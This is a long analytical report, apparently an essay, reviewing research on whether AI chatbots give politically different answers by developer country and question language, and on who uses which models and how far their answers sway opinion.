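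The choice of questions supports this criticism. Policy Genome took all seven of its questions from Russian propaganda. A test based on false American claims, such as those about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, might rank the same chatbots differently. Samokhodskyi himself has asked what chatbots would say about Greenland or Venezuela. Ortu and colleagues deliberately focused on "historically or currently controversial regimes", and 84% of their events come from seven countries. They compiled both versions of each event without professional historians.

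The scoring can also use a Western baseline. In the study by Noels and colleagues, nine of the 14 models are American, French or Israeli. If all 14 describe a person, 12 must mention a point for it to reach the 80% threshold, so a point that all nine leave out cannot count as an omission, even if every Chinese and Russian model mentions it. The researchers acknowledge that their method may overstate omissions by non-Western models. They also used a Gemini model to detect omissions, and in Chupilkin's experiment a later Gemini model was the harshest of the four models on China and Russia.

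Taiwan is the clearest case. Every Chinese model failed Ko's benchmark, which required answers to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, and Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. But the United States government takes no position on Taiwan's sovereignty, so an accurate statement of American policy would probably fail too.

Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea. De Bie told Dolan that it "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model's answers always emphasise some things over others. The researchers prefer to map how models differ without calling any of them unbiased.

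This argument is convincing about emphasis, the choice of questions and moral judgements of leaders, but much weaker on matters of fact. UN investigators documented that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, and whether that happened doesn't depend on the culture of the person asking. Many non-Western countries also agree that Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022, the UN General Assembly, where Western countries are a minority, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5. The question of who "provoked" the war, however, asks for a judgement about causes, so Policy Genome had a weaker case when it faulted Grok for hedging on it.

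A judge's origin also seems to matter less for facts than the critic might expect. Ortu and colleagues used two American AI judges and a Chinese one from the Qwen family. The Chinese judge was the most lenient of the three towards every model, but it ranked the five models in the same order as OpenAI's judge, with both American models ahead of Qwen.

### Where models from all regions agree

Models from rival countries agree on more about the war in Ukraine than their governments do. *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026), from Harvard's Russia Matters project, reports the answers that Claude, Alice, DeepSeek, Mistral and a Ukrainian chatbot, Lapathoniia, gave to nine questions in English on 21 July 2026. All five called the conflict a war rather than a "special military operation", the Kremlin's term, and said that ending it would require both Russia and Ukraine.

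Four of the models named Russia or Vladimir Putin as having started the war. Alice first replied in Russian that it was best to remain silent, then answered "Russia" when the testers told it to respond in English. Answers about who was responsible for the war continuing differed, but not along bloc lines. DeepSeek and Mistral both blamed Russia and Ukraine, while Claude put the main responsibility on Russia. Only the Ukrainian chatbot described Russia as having the advantage.

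Models from different countries also agree about political leaders. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked five American models, two Chinese ones and a French one 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. On a scale from −1 to +1, all eight rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones, in both English and Mandarin. In English, the gap was larger for DeepSeek (0.18) and Qwen (0.19) than for GPT-4o (0.15). The questions came from American and European opinion surveys and may have favoured democratic leaders, but that wouldn't explain why the Chinese models answered them so much like the American ones.

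In Mandarin, the gap shrank for six of the eight models, and DeepSeek's fell to 0.05. Alice's answers changed even more between languages. In July, it wrote in English that international legal analysis had described Russia's use of force as an act of aggression. Six months earlier, answering in Russian, it had blamed Ukraine and the West for starting the war.

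## Does the language of the question matter more than the country of the developer?

If a model's answers depend mainly on the company that built it, shared knowledge will divide according to which product people use. Users could see other answers by opening another app, and a government could deepen the divide by blocking foreign apps. If the answers depend mainly on the language of the question, one global model could divide its users by language even if no country had a model of its own.

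A strong language effect would also divide people by language rather than by country. A Russian speaker in Riga would read the same answers as one in Moscow, and different answers from a Latvian-speaking neighbour. Two people writing in English from Lagos and Chicago would read the same answers, regardless of relations between their governments. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points to the further problem that when one company serves several language groups through the same product, none of them can see what the others receive.

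For many people, the effects of language and developer country are combined. A person in Ohio probably asks an American model in English, and a person in Wuhan probably asks a Chinese model in Chinese, so the difference between their answers reflects both. Separating the effects shows how much their answers would still differ if they used the same model, each in their own language.

### How one country's censorship reaches another country's models

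The most thorough work on the language effect is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that a government that controls the press also shapes the text foreign companies collect to train their models. They tested this in six studies, five of them about China.

The first study searched training data for text copied from state media. It used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Of 189 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open collection of web text, about 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with those articles. That is 41 times the number of pages that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched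 ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested their models indirectly. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The training data therefore probably included the state media phrases.

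For the third study, the researchers gave extra pretraining to Llama 2, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They used three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects, so more Chinese text alone doesn't explain the result. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

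The fourth study compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read the answers in pairs, unlabelled and translated into the same language. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. When the comparison was repeated with an AI judge and more models, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and higher, at 84.0%, for the larger GPT-4o.

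These percentages count how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model that was very slightly more favourable to Beijing in every Chinese-language answer would score 100%. The figures are therefore good evidence that a language effect exists, but a poor guide to how much the answers differ between two publics.

In the fifth study, the researchers used questions people had typed, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. The sixth extended the test to 37 countries, not including China or Russia, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or those in the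 national language were slightly more critical.

Waight and colleagues say none of these studies is decisive alone. Their collection of state media is incomplete, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They also do not know how closely their extra pretraining resembles what companies do. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they add that recently added documents influence a model more, which would exaggerate the Llama result. They have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to shape the models.

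The 37-country result is the easiest to explain in other ways, because the countries differ in more than press freedom. For instance, there is much less text online in Turkmen than in Norwegian, and a model trained on little text about a government may describe it blandly even if officials scripted none of that text. The China studies make the researchers' explanation more plausible, because in those studies they could identify the scripted text and observe its effect on a model.

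The models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, so the team reran the studies with newer ones. Good Authority reports that the findings held, including for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

### Measuring both effects on the same questions

All the commercial models in the *Nature* paper are American, so it can't show whether language matters more than origin. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the two directly. They took 30 issues concerning China from American news and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese news, then asked two American and two Chinese models for help writing about them. A typical request was for a letter to the user's boss or an outline for a report. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in English and half in Chinese.

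An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human readers, gave each text one of six labels: only favourable to the issue, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly unfavourable, only unfavourable, or a refusal. The researchers then compared sets of texts using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how differently the labels are distributed. It is zero when two sets have the same share of each label and highest when they have no label in common. If a model's texts were 10% favourable, 50% neutral and 40% unfavourable in one language, and 30%, 50% and 20% in another, the divergence would be about 0.06 on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1.

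Averaged over the 60 issues, the divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between countries of origin. Language mattered more, but only by about a fifth. Because there were two models from each country, a different choice of models could plausibly make country matter more.

The balance also depended on the subject. Language mattered more for many issues concerning China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the country's handling of COVID-19. The developer's country mattered more for most issues concerning the United States, such as its economic policy and its influence in Latin America. Lim and Röttger suggest that English and Chinese training texts present different viewpoints. That would fit the *Nature* findings, since the Chinese government controls what Chinese-language media publish about China far more tightly than anyone controls the English-language press.

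The paper's published percentages can also show how far apart two publics would be. The table below gives the share of favourable texts minus the share of unfavourable ones on the issues concerning China, in percentage points:

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 |
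| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 |

The two American models average −25.0 in English, and the two Chinese models average +25.7 in Chinese. If Americans and Chinese each used their own country's models in their own language, they would read texts about 51 points apart on these issues. If both used the American models, still in their own languages, the gap would shrink by only about half, to 26 points. If both used the Chinese models, it would shrink by less than a fifth.

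The same calculation would mislead on the issues concerning the United States. One of them is "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", and a text that welcomed this would count as favourable.

### Where the developer matters more

For refusals, the country of the developer matters more than the language of the question. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the rest.

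The two results are compatible because the studies measured different behaviour. Pan and Xu chose many of their questions because China's government had suppressed the subject, and they measured whether the models answered at all. Lim and Röttger took subjects from the news and mostly measured the tone of the models' writing. None of their models refused more than 5.3% of requests in either language. A company that wants to keep a dissident's name out of its product has reason to block it in every language, but it may never have considered the tone of a report on China's electric cars.

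The effects may also arise at different stages of training. When Bladon and Bent made models choose between two countries, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China in English before post-training and favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of their seven models moved in the direction the developer's nationality would suggest.

Even before post-training, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, as Waight and colleagues would expect from pretraining text. After post-training, the language effect was less consistent. Five models were more favourable to China in Chinese, but Qwen's odds of favouring China fell from about 18 to 1 in English to 7 to 1 in Chinese. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and Mistral's rarely answered in the required form before post-training. The results still suggest that pretraining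 produces much of the language effect and post-training much of the origin effect.

The developer's country has a very large effect on answers about Taiwan's status, a subject on which Chinese developers have strong reasons to be careful in post-training. The evidence comes from Ko, the Taiwanese legislator who gave a pass only to answers that acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. That standard takes one side, but the scores can still measure how much answers change with the language of the question and the developer's country, because every model was asked the same ten questions and marked the same way.

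Averaging the scores by country gives these results:

| Models | Average score in Chinese | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Ten American models | 8.1 out of 10 | 8.8 out of 10 |
| Six Chinese models | 2.5 out of 10 | 1.7 out of 10 |

Changing the language of the question moves either group's score by less than one point, while changing the developer's country moves it by between 5.6 and 7.1 points. Someone in Taipei would notice a much bigger change after switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek than after switching from Chinese to English.

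Ko notes a different pattern in several Chinese models, which did worse in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suggests that its developer may have tuned the English answers to spread Beijing's position abroad, but acknowledges this is speculative.

A simpler explanation is the script. Ko's Chinese questions used the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, not the simplified ones of mainland China. Text in traditional characters is more likely to come from Taiwan, so a model may have learned to associate the script with Taiwanese views. The comparison therefore doesn't show how DeepSeek answers a mainland user. It also rests on very few questions. Ko reports a statistically significant language difference only for DeepSeek Chat (p = 0.046), and that figure comes from an approximation that is unreliable for such a small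 sample. An exact version of the same test gives p = 0.125.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Comparisons of Chinese and English can't show whether language effects follow wider divisions between countries. Maxim Chupilkin tested this in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (September 2026). He wrote ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, with one statement in each pair leaning towards Russia and the other towards Ukraine. In one pair, for example, the first statement gave NATO's expansion substantial responsibility for the war, and the second gave it to Russia's foreign policy. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored their agreement with every statement ten times in each language.

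The balance for a language is the average agreement with the Russia-leaning statements minus the average agreement with the Ukraine-leaning ones. It can run from −100 to +100, and a negative figure leans towards Ukraine. These are some of the results, averaged over the three models:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin | −42.7 |
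| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

To compare the answers with politics, Chupilkin matched each language to the countries where it is official. Countries whose languages produced relatively Russia-leaning answers tended to have publics that viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to their economies (−0.71 across 41) and to support it less in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Going by the squared correlations, the lean of the answers accounts for about a third of the variation in public opinion, half of that in aid and 15% of that in UN votes, so the answers loosely follow the world's political divisions.

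Part of the pattern could come from how well the models work in each language. There is little text online in Sango, and a model that processes a statement poorly may give it a middling score. Since the scores in every language lean towards Ukraine overall, middling scores bring the balance closer to zero, which the study's map shows as relatively Russia-leaning. Poor translations could have the same effect, and software both produced and checked the translations. Neither problem is likely to explain the results for Russian and Mandarin, which these models handle well.

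Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages have spread through the world's languages and into training data, but he did not trace any of them. The association with public opinion also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people who view Russia favourably write favourable things about it and models learn from that writing.

Even in Russian, the models' answers agreed much more with the Ukrainian side than with the Russian side. A Kremlin supporter in Moscow who accepted them would move towards the view that prevails in Kyiv, even though the answers would be milder than those a Ukrainian would read. One global model could therefore narrow the gap between the two publics even if its answers differ by language.

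A model adapted for one public may not favour that public's side. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. For each of ten disputed claims about Ukraine, the models had to divide 100% between the well-documented account and the Russian narrative. With the more detailed of two prompts, written in Russian, the original Gemma gave the documented account an average of 70%. Saiga, the Russian-oriented version, gave it 78%, and Lapa, a Ukrainian-oriented one, 50.5%.

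Switching from English to Russian moved Lapa further below the group's average and Saiga further above it. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that language amplifies whatever disposition a model already has. They suspect that Lapa's developers trained it mainly on everyday and literary Ukrainian, which would have taught it little about answering Russian propaganda. The percentages may be unreliable, because they sometimes contradicted the text beside them. One of Gemma's answers described the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation as significantly stronger but gave that position 35%.

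### Language effects on ordinary politics

Most political questions don't set one country against another. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 subjects, including immigration, gender and AI regulation. In each language, they asked every model to write passages for a position, against it and neutral on it, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

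Differences involving language accounted for about 7% of all the variation, and differences involving the model for between 1% and 2%. These were 62% and 12% of the systematic variation, which made up only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between the ten prompts the researchers used for the same task, so how a user phrases a request matters more than either the language or the model.

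The method also misses some of the effect of the developer's country. Each model writes its own case for and against, so a model that presents both sides in a biased way can still place its neutral passages halfway between them. A Chinese and an American model could describe democracy in very different terms and get the same score.

Whether differences between languages divide blocs depends on the direction of those differences as much as their size. Amayuelas and colleagues found that no language leaned consistently one way. Two languages that diverged on one subject could converge or swap places on another, and the pattern matched neither a map of cultural values nor a division of the world into civilisations better than chance. Differences like these would vary the answers people get without dividing blocs. On the war in Ukraine, by contrast, the language differences followed political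 alignments, perhaps because governments and publics had already taken sides in their own languages.

Some of the differences could come from translation, since all 11 models received the same translated phrases. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* checked for this with five models that took a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. The broad pattern held when the Spanish and French versions came from independent translators. But differences on such questionnaires can be small. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass, whose two axes each run from −10 to +10, and rarely moved it into a different quarter of the chart.

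Developers may be able to remove much of the language effect. Switzerland is a good place to study this effect because its citizens vote on the same proposals in four national languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models voted on Swiss proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, and Mistral on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

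That consistency doesn't necessarily extend to subjects on which a government controls the press. When Ozerov tested 25 recent models on Chinese politics in October 2026, most, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The gaps between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. China's release test may help explain the larger gaps, since companies preparing for it would presumably concentrate on questions in Chinese.

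The finding also makes the two effects harder to rank. If Chinese models vary more with language, the developer's country will seem to matter little in English and a lot in Chinese, as it does in Lim and Röttger's figures. On issues concerning China, the American and Chinese models they tested were about 9 points apart in English and 24 points apart in Chinese.

### Language as a clue to the audience

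A model may also use the language of a question to infer who is asking, and adjust its answer to suit a reader in Shanghai or Chicago. Ozerov's test of hidden instructions supports this. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when told that a company in mainland China was using them than when told that an American company was. The questions were the same, so the models' training text in each language can't explain the difference.

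The small gap Ozerov found between simplified and traditional Chinese fits this explanation, because the script suggests where a user lives. It fits the training-data explanation equally well, since mainland and Taiwanese authors write different things. Both mechanisms could contribute to the gap.

A language effect and adaptation to a presumed audience would call for different remedies. Waight and colleagues note that a company could hide the language effect by translating every question behind the scenes or by further training, though state media would still influence the answers. If a model also adapts to its presumed audience, translation would not be enough, because other details in its instructions could reveal the user's country. An American company could then give people in two countries different answers in the same language without deciding to. Ozerov varied only the stated location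 of a company, so whether an individual user's location has the same effect remains untested.

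## Who uses which models, and how often do they ask about politics?

The second premise of the fragmentation argument is that different blocs use different models, and mainland China comes closest to fitting it. China's firewall blocks ChatGPT and Gemini, and neither OpenAI nor Google offers them there, so people need a VPN, software that routes their connection through another country, to use either one.

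The most popular chatbot in China is Doubao, from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It had 382 million monthly users in mid-2026, compared with 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to figures from the Chinese data company QuestMobile summarised in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). These figures add up to 679 million, but QuestMobile counted only 499 million people using any stand-alone AI app, so many must use more than one. They can compare answers, but all these apps operate under the same Chinese rules.

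Researchers have tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi far more often than Doubao, even though Doubao has more users. Those three are easier to study because anyone can download a version of them, but their answers may be a poor guide to what most Chinese users read.

Chinese users also open these apps often. In September 2026 the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or just under two minutes each time, according to *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一* (李, 2026). DeepSeek users averaged 65.9 uses and Qwen users fewer than 20. Multiplying these rates by the mid-year numbers of users suggests that, in total, people use Doubao about three times as often as DeepSeek and at least eight times as often as Qwen.

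Counts of monthly users can be very misleading without such rates. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Qwen's count rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, when companies were handing out cash for the Spring Festival, then fell below 190 million. Its June figure for Doubao is 528 million because it includes users of the website as well as the app. Neither count covers the AI apps that Chinese phone makers build into their devices, which have 755 million users according to *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026).

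The most widely quoted figure for China, from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), gives DeepSeek 89% of the market in the second half of 2025. That is probably wrong. Doubao has grown since then, but DeepSeek seems unlikely to have gone from near-monopoly to a distant third in about half a year. A likelier explanation is that Microsoft estimates AI use from data its own products collect, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, and those products capture little app use on Chinese phones. The report explains how Microsoft estimates the number of AI users but not how it calculates each chatbot's share. Missing phone data may also distort its shares for other countries, especially where a local phone app is popular.

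### Where American companies stay away

Microsoft put DeepSeek's share of the Russian market at 43% in late 2025, but Russian figures from 2026 show domestic chatbots leading. Сергеева (2026), in *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла вдвое — всего за год*, reported that AI services reached 55% of Russians over 12 in September, and that Yandex's Alice led with 59 million monthly users. In June, VerKo (2026), in *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini*, reported that Alice and Sberbank's GigaChat had overtaken their foreign rivals.

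Foreign models have a large audience in Russia. Sostav.ru's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026) reports that domestic services have 63% of the weekly audience, which leaves more than a third for foreign ones, and possibly more if some people use both. According to Ведомости's *«Алиса AI» вошла в топ‑3 самых популярных нейросетей в России* (2026), a ranking of popularity among social media users that spring put ChatGPT first, Claude second and Alice third. People who are active on social media may not be typical, but Claude came second even though its developer, Anthropic, doesn't offer it in Russia. A Russian who asks about Bucha could therefore get an answer from a Russian, Chinese or American model, depending on which app they use.

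Microsoft's other high figures for DeepSeek's share are 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. Euronews (2026) adds that DeepSeek did well in Syria and Iran. Microsoft notes that these are places where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. In Cuba and Iran, American sanctions and the companies' own rules keep ChatGPT out, so a population can come to rely on another region's models without its own government blocking anything. But relatively few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI, so even a large share there means few users.

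### Where people can choose

People in the United States and the European Union can use almost any chatbot, and few choose a Chinese one. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's adoption remained low in North America and Europe. Western governments' bans on DeepSeek explain little of this, because they mostly concern security on official systems. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred it from government use, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), a summary of an article in East Asia Forum. Australian civil servants can still use DeepSeek at home.

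It is harder to tell which models people use in India, Latin America and Southeast Asia, because Microsoft gives exact shares for DeepSeek only in China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba. According to an article summarised by IANS, mainstream consumers outside China overwhelmingly choose American models. If that is true in Delhi, São Paulo and Jakarta, people there mostly use the same products as people in Chicago, and any difference in the answers they read comes from the language of the question.

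Africa is a partial exception. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there is two to four times higher than in other regions, and Euronews names Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda among the countries where it has done well. DeepSeek's share is low in most other regions, so even four times that share can be a minority. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which helps its adoption. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), DeepSeek's popularity in many places also correlated with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, so some users may never have decided to use a Chinese model.

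DeepSeek may be becoming less popular abroad. IANS reports that estimated downloads of its app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of almost 60% in the half-yearly rate. But downloads count new installs, so they include people who deleted the app after a day and leave out people who installed it earlier and still use it daily. In China, DeepSeek's existing users opened the app 5.8% more often in September than in June, according to QuestMobile.

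Most people in most countries still do not use a chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in early 2026. The figure was 47.8% in France, 31.3% in the United States and 15.4% across the Global South. China's official internet centre counted more than 700 million users by June, or about half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

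### Chinese models under other names

App rankings miss people who use a Chinese model without knowing it. Colville and colleagues report that by September 2025, total downloads of Qwen models on Hugging Face had passed those of Meta's Llama. The licences on these models don't require a company to tell customers which one its product runs on. A growing number of Silicon Valley companies were also building on models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

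Qwen's downloads record what developers do, not how many people use the model. One download might run a chatbot with a million users or sit on a student's laptop, and servers can download the same file repeatedly. Colville and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of 292 European AI users said they would be willing to use Chinese models, but it doesn't show how many do.

According to IANS, most large enterprises either contract directly with American providers or run models through the big American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are much less common. This is a reason to think hidden use is smaller than the downloads suggest. It would leave start-ups, small developers and governments seeking a cheap "sovereign" model as the most likely to build on Chinese models. Many of their products write code or sort invoices, and users don't ask those products about subjects like Xinjiang. General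 chatbots for the public, like Malaysia's NurAI, matter most because their users do ask such questions and a slant can survive in a downloaded model.

Putting visible and hidden use together gives a rough picture of who meets what:

| Population | Models people mostly use | Other models they may meet |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Chinese | American, through a VPN |
| Russia | Russian | American and Chinese, both widely used |
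| Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Syria | Mixed, with DeepSeek prominent | American, despite restrictions |
| United States and EU | American | Chinese, mostly inside other products |
| India, Latin America, Southeast Asia | American, on limited evidence | Chinese, openly or inside local products |
| Parts of Africa | American, on limited evidence | DeepSeek, for a sizeable minority |

The second premise is therefore mostly true of China and the rest of the world, half true of Russia, and mostly false of the West and the developing countries that share its chatbots. Even this may overstate how many people see more than one region's answers, because a country can have three popular chatbots while each of its citizens uses only one. Checking this in Russia would require data on how many individuals use both, say, Alice and ChatGPT, which the published totals don't include.

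### How often people ask about politics

In most countries, few people use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across the countries it surveyed did so in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% called AI their main source of news. The institute's surveys have usually not covered mainland China or Russia, the two countries where these figures would be most useful.

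Those who do ask are mostly people who already follow the news. The share who ask was 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among those who get news once a day. It was 17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest, and about 15% among people on the far left and far right. These users have plenty of other sources, so a chatbot's answer on Taiwan is unlikely to be the first they have read.

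They most often used chatbots to ask follow-up questions (42%), but 33% asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. That use ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom. It is more directly relevant to what countries hold in common as knowledge than requests for the latest news are, because a model that steered users away from foreign newspapers would affect which sources they trust. Among users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

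The Reuters figures cover only stand-alone chatbots, not the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Google withholds these summaries for some breaking news but shows them for background questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" If they are counted, probably more than 10% of people read an AI's account of current affairs each week, many without having set out to.

American surveys ask about politics more directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide how to vote. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, found that 23% used chatbots to learn more about a current issue and 24%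 to check something they had seen or heard. About 56% never used them to learn about politics.

That last figure implies that 44% of American adults use chatbots for politics at least occasionally. Yet Microsoft estimates that only 31.3% of working-age Americans used any generative AI in the same quarter. Part of the gap comes from the different periods covered. Someone who used a chatbot only once last year, to ask about politics, could truthfully tell Verasight that they use chatbots for politics, but wouldn't appear in Microsoft's figure for the quarter. Some people may also exaggerate, and those who agree to answer online surveys may be unusually fond of technology. Microsoft could be undercounting too. The share of Americans who consult AI about politics is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

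There is no comparable figure for China. Xinhua reports that 76% of generative AI users, more than 500 million people, use it to answer questions, but this figure doesn't separate political questions from others. Users who have seen an answer disappear from the screen may also avoid asking about politics.

Chat logs record what people actually type, so they aren't distorted by faulty memory or boasting. But each set of logs comes from one company, so it can't show what the same person asked elsewhere. Someone also has to decide what counts as political. A pupil's request for help with an essay on the Opium Wars might be classed as "homework", although the answer could give one country's version of the history.

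Logs also measure a share of conversations, whereas surveys measure a share of people, and the two can differ widely. Suppose every Doubao user asked one political question a month. A survey would find that 100% of them use it for politics, while a log would show politics in about 1.4% of uses (one in 72), even though Doubao would be answering 382 million political questions a month. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists search and work as the most common uses of chatbots in the United States, so a low political share would not be surprising in US logs either.

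These rates can replace the earlier guess, in the formula for how far models move two blocs apart, that a quarter of each bloc asks. With that guess, the gap in the example grew by 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. It would grow by 0.06 points with the Reuters Institute's 10% and by 0.26 with the 44% that Verasight's survey implies. The weekly figure is probably too low, because more people will ask at some point in a year than in any one week. But most of the politics in these surveys is domestic, and an American who asks about a Senate candidate learns little about Crimea. If only one in five of the people who ask ever raises a question that divides the blocs, the gap would grow by only 0.01 to 0.05 points.

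## Do a model's answers change what people believe?

No published experiment seems to have shown people a Chinese or Russian model's answers to contested questions, or censored answers of any kind, and then measured what they believed. Several experiments have used Chinese models, but on subjects such as British housing and American taxes. The third premise of the fragmentation argument therefore rests on indirect evidence.

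Most of that evidence comes from models that researchers had instructed to change people's minds. Regional models seldom have such instructions. Their answers have an undisclosed slant, leave something out or are refusals, and far fewer experiments cover these kinds of answers.

### Models told to persuade

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in Britain each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. Each model had instructions to persuade the person of a particular position. On a scale from 0 to 100, these conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards that position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

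Reading a single message is enough to produce much of this effect. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that reading the message alone moved people about 7 points. This matters because many users ask one question, read the answer and leave.

Models persuaded people most when they supplied many facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 points, but the claims didn't have to be true. When researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An answer on Taiwan that follows the official line and cites old gazetteers, the Cairo Declaration and Resolution 2758 contains many checkable claims, so it may be more convincing than a slogan alone.

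Experiments with voters had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American, Canadian and Polish voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to its abstract, the effects on candidate preference were larger than those of typical video adverts. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a published summary of the experiments.

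Models can also change beliefs about facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, enough to move someone in the middle of a group past about 17% of its members.

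*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same method can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Researchers asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a model that argued for it or against it.

### Slants that nobody announces

A model can influence opinions without being told to persuade and without stating anything false. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and a 1968 student protest movement, from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those who read Wikipedia's when asked about related issues, such as whether strikes are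 appropriate. The effect doubled when the researchers told GPT-4o to take a liberal view of the events.

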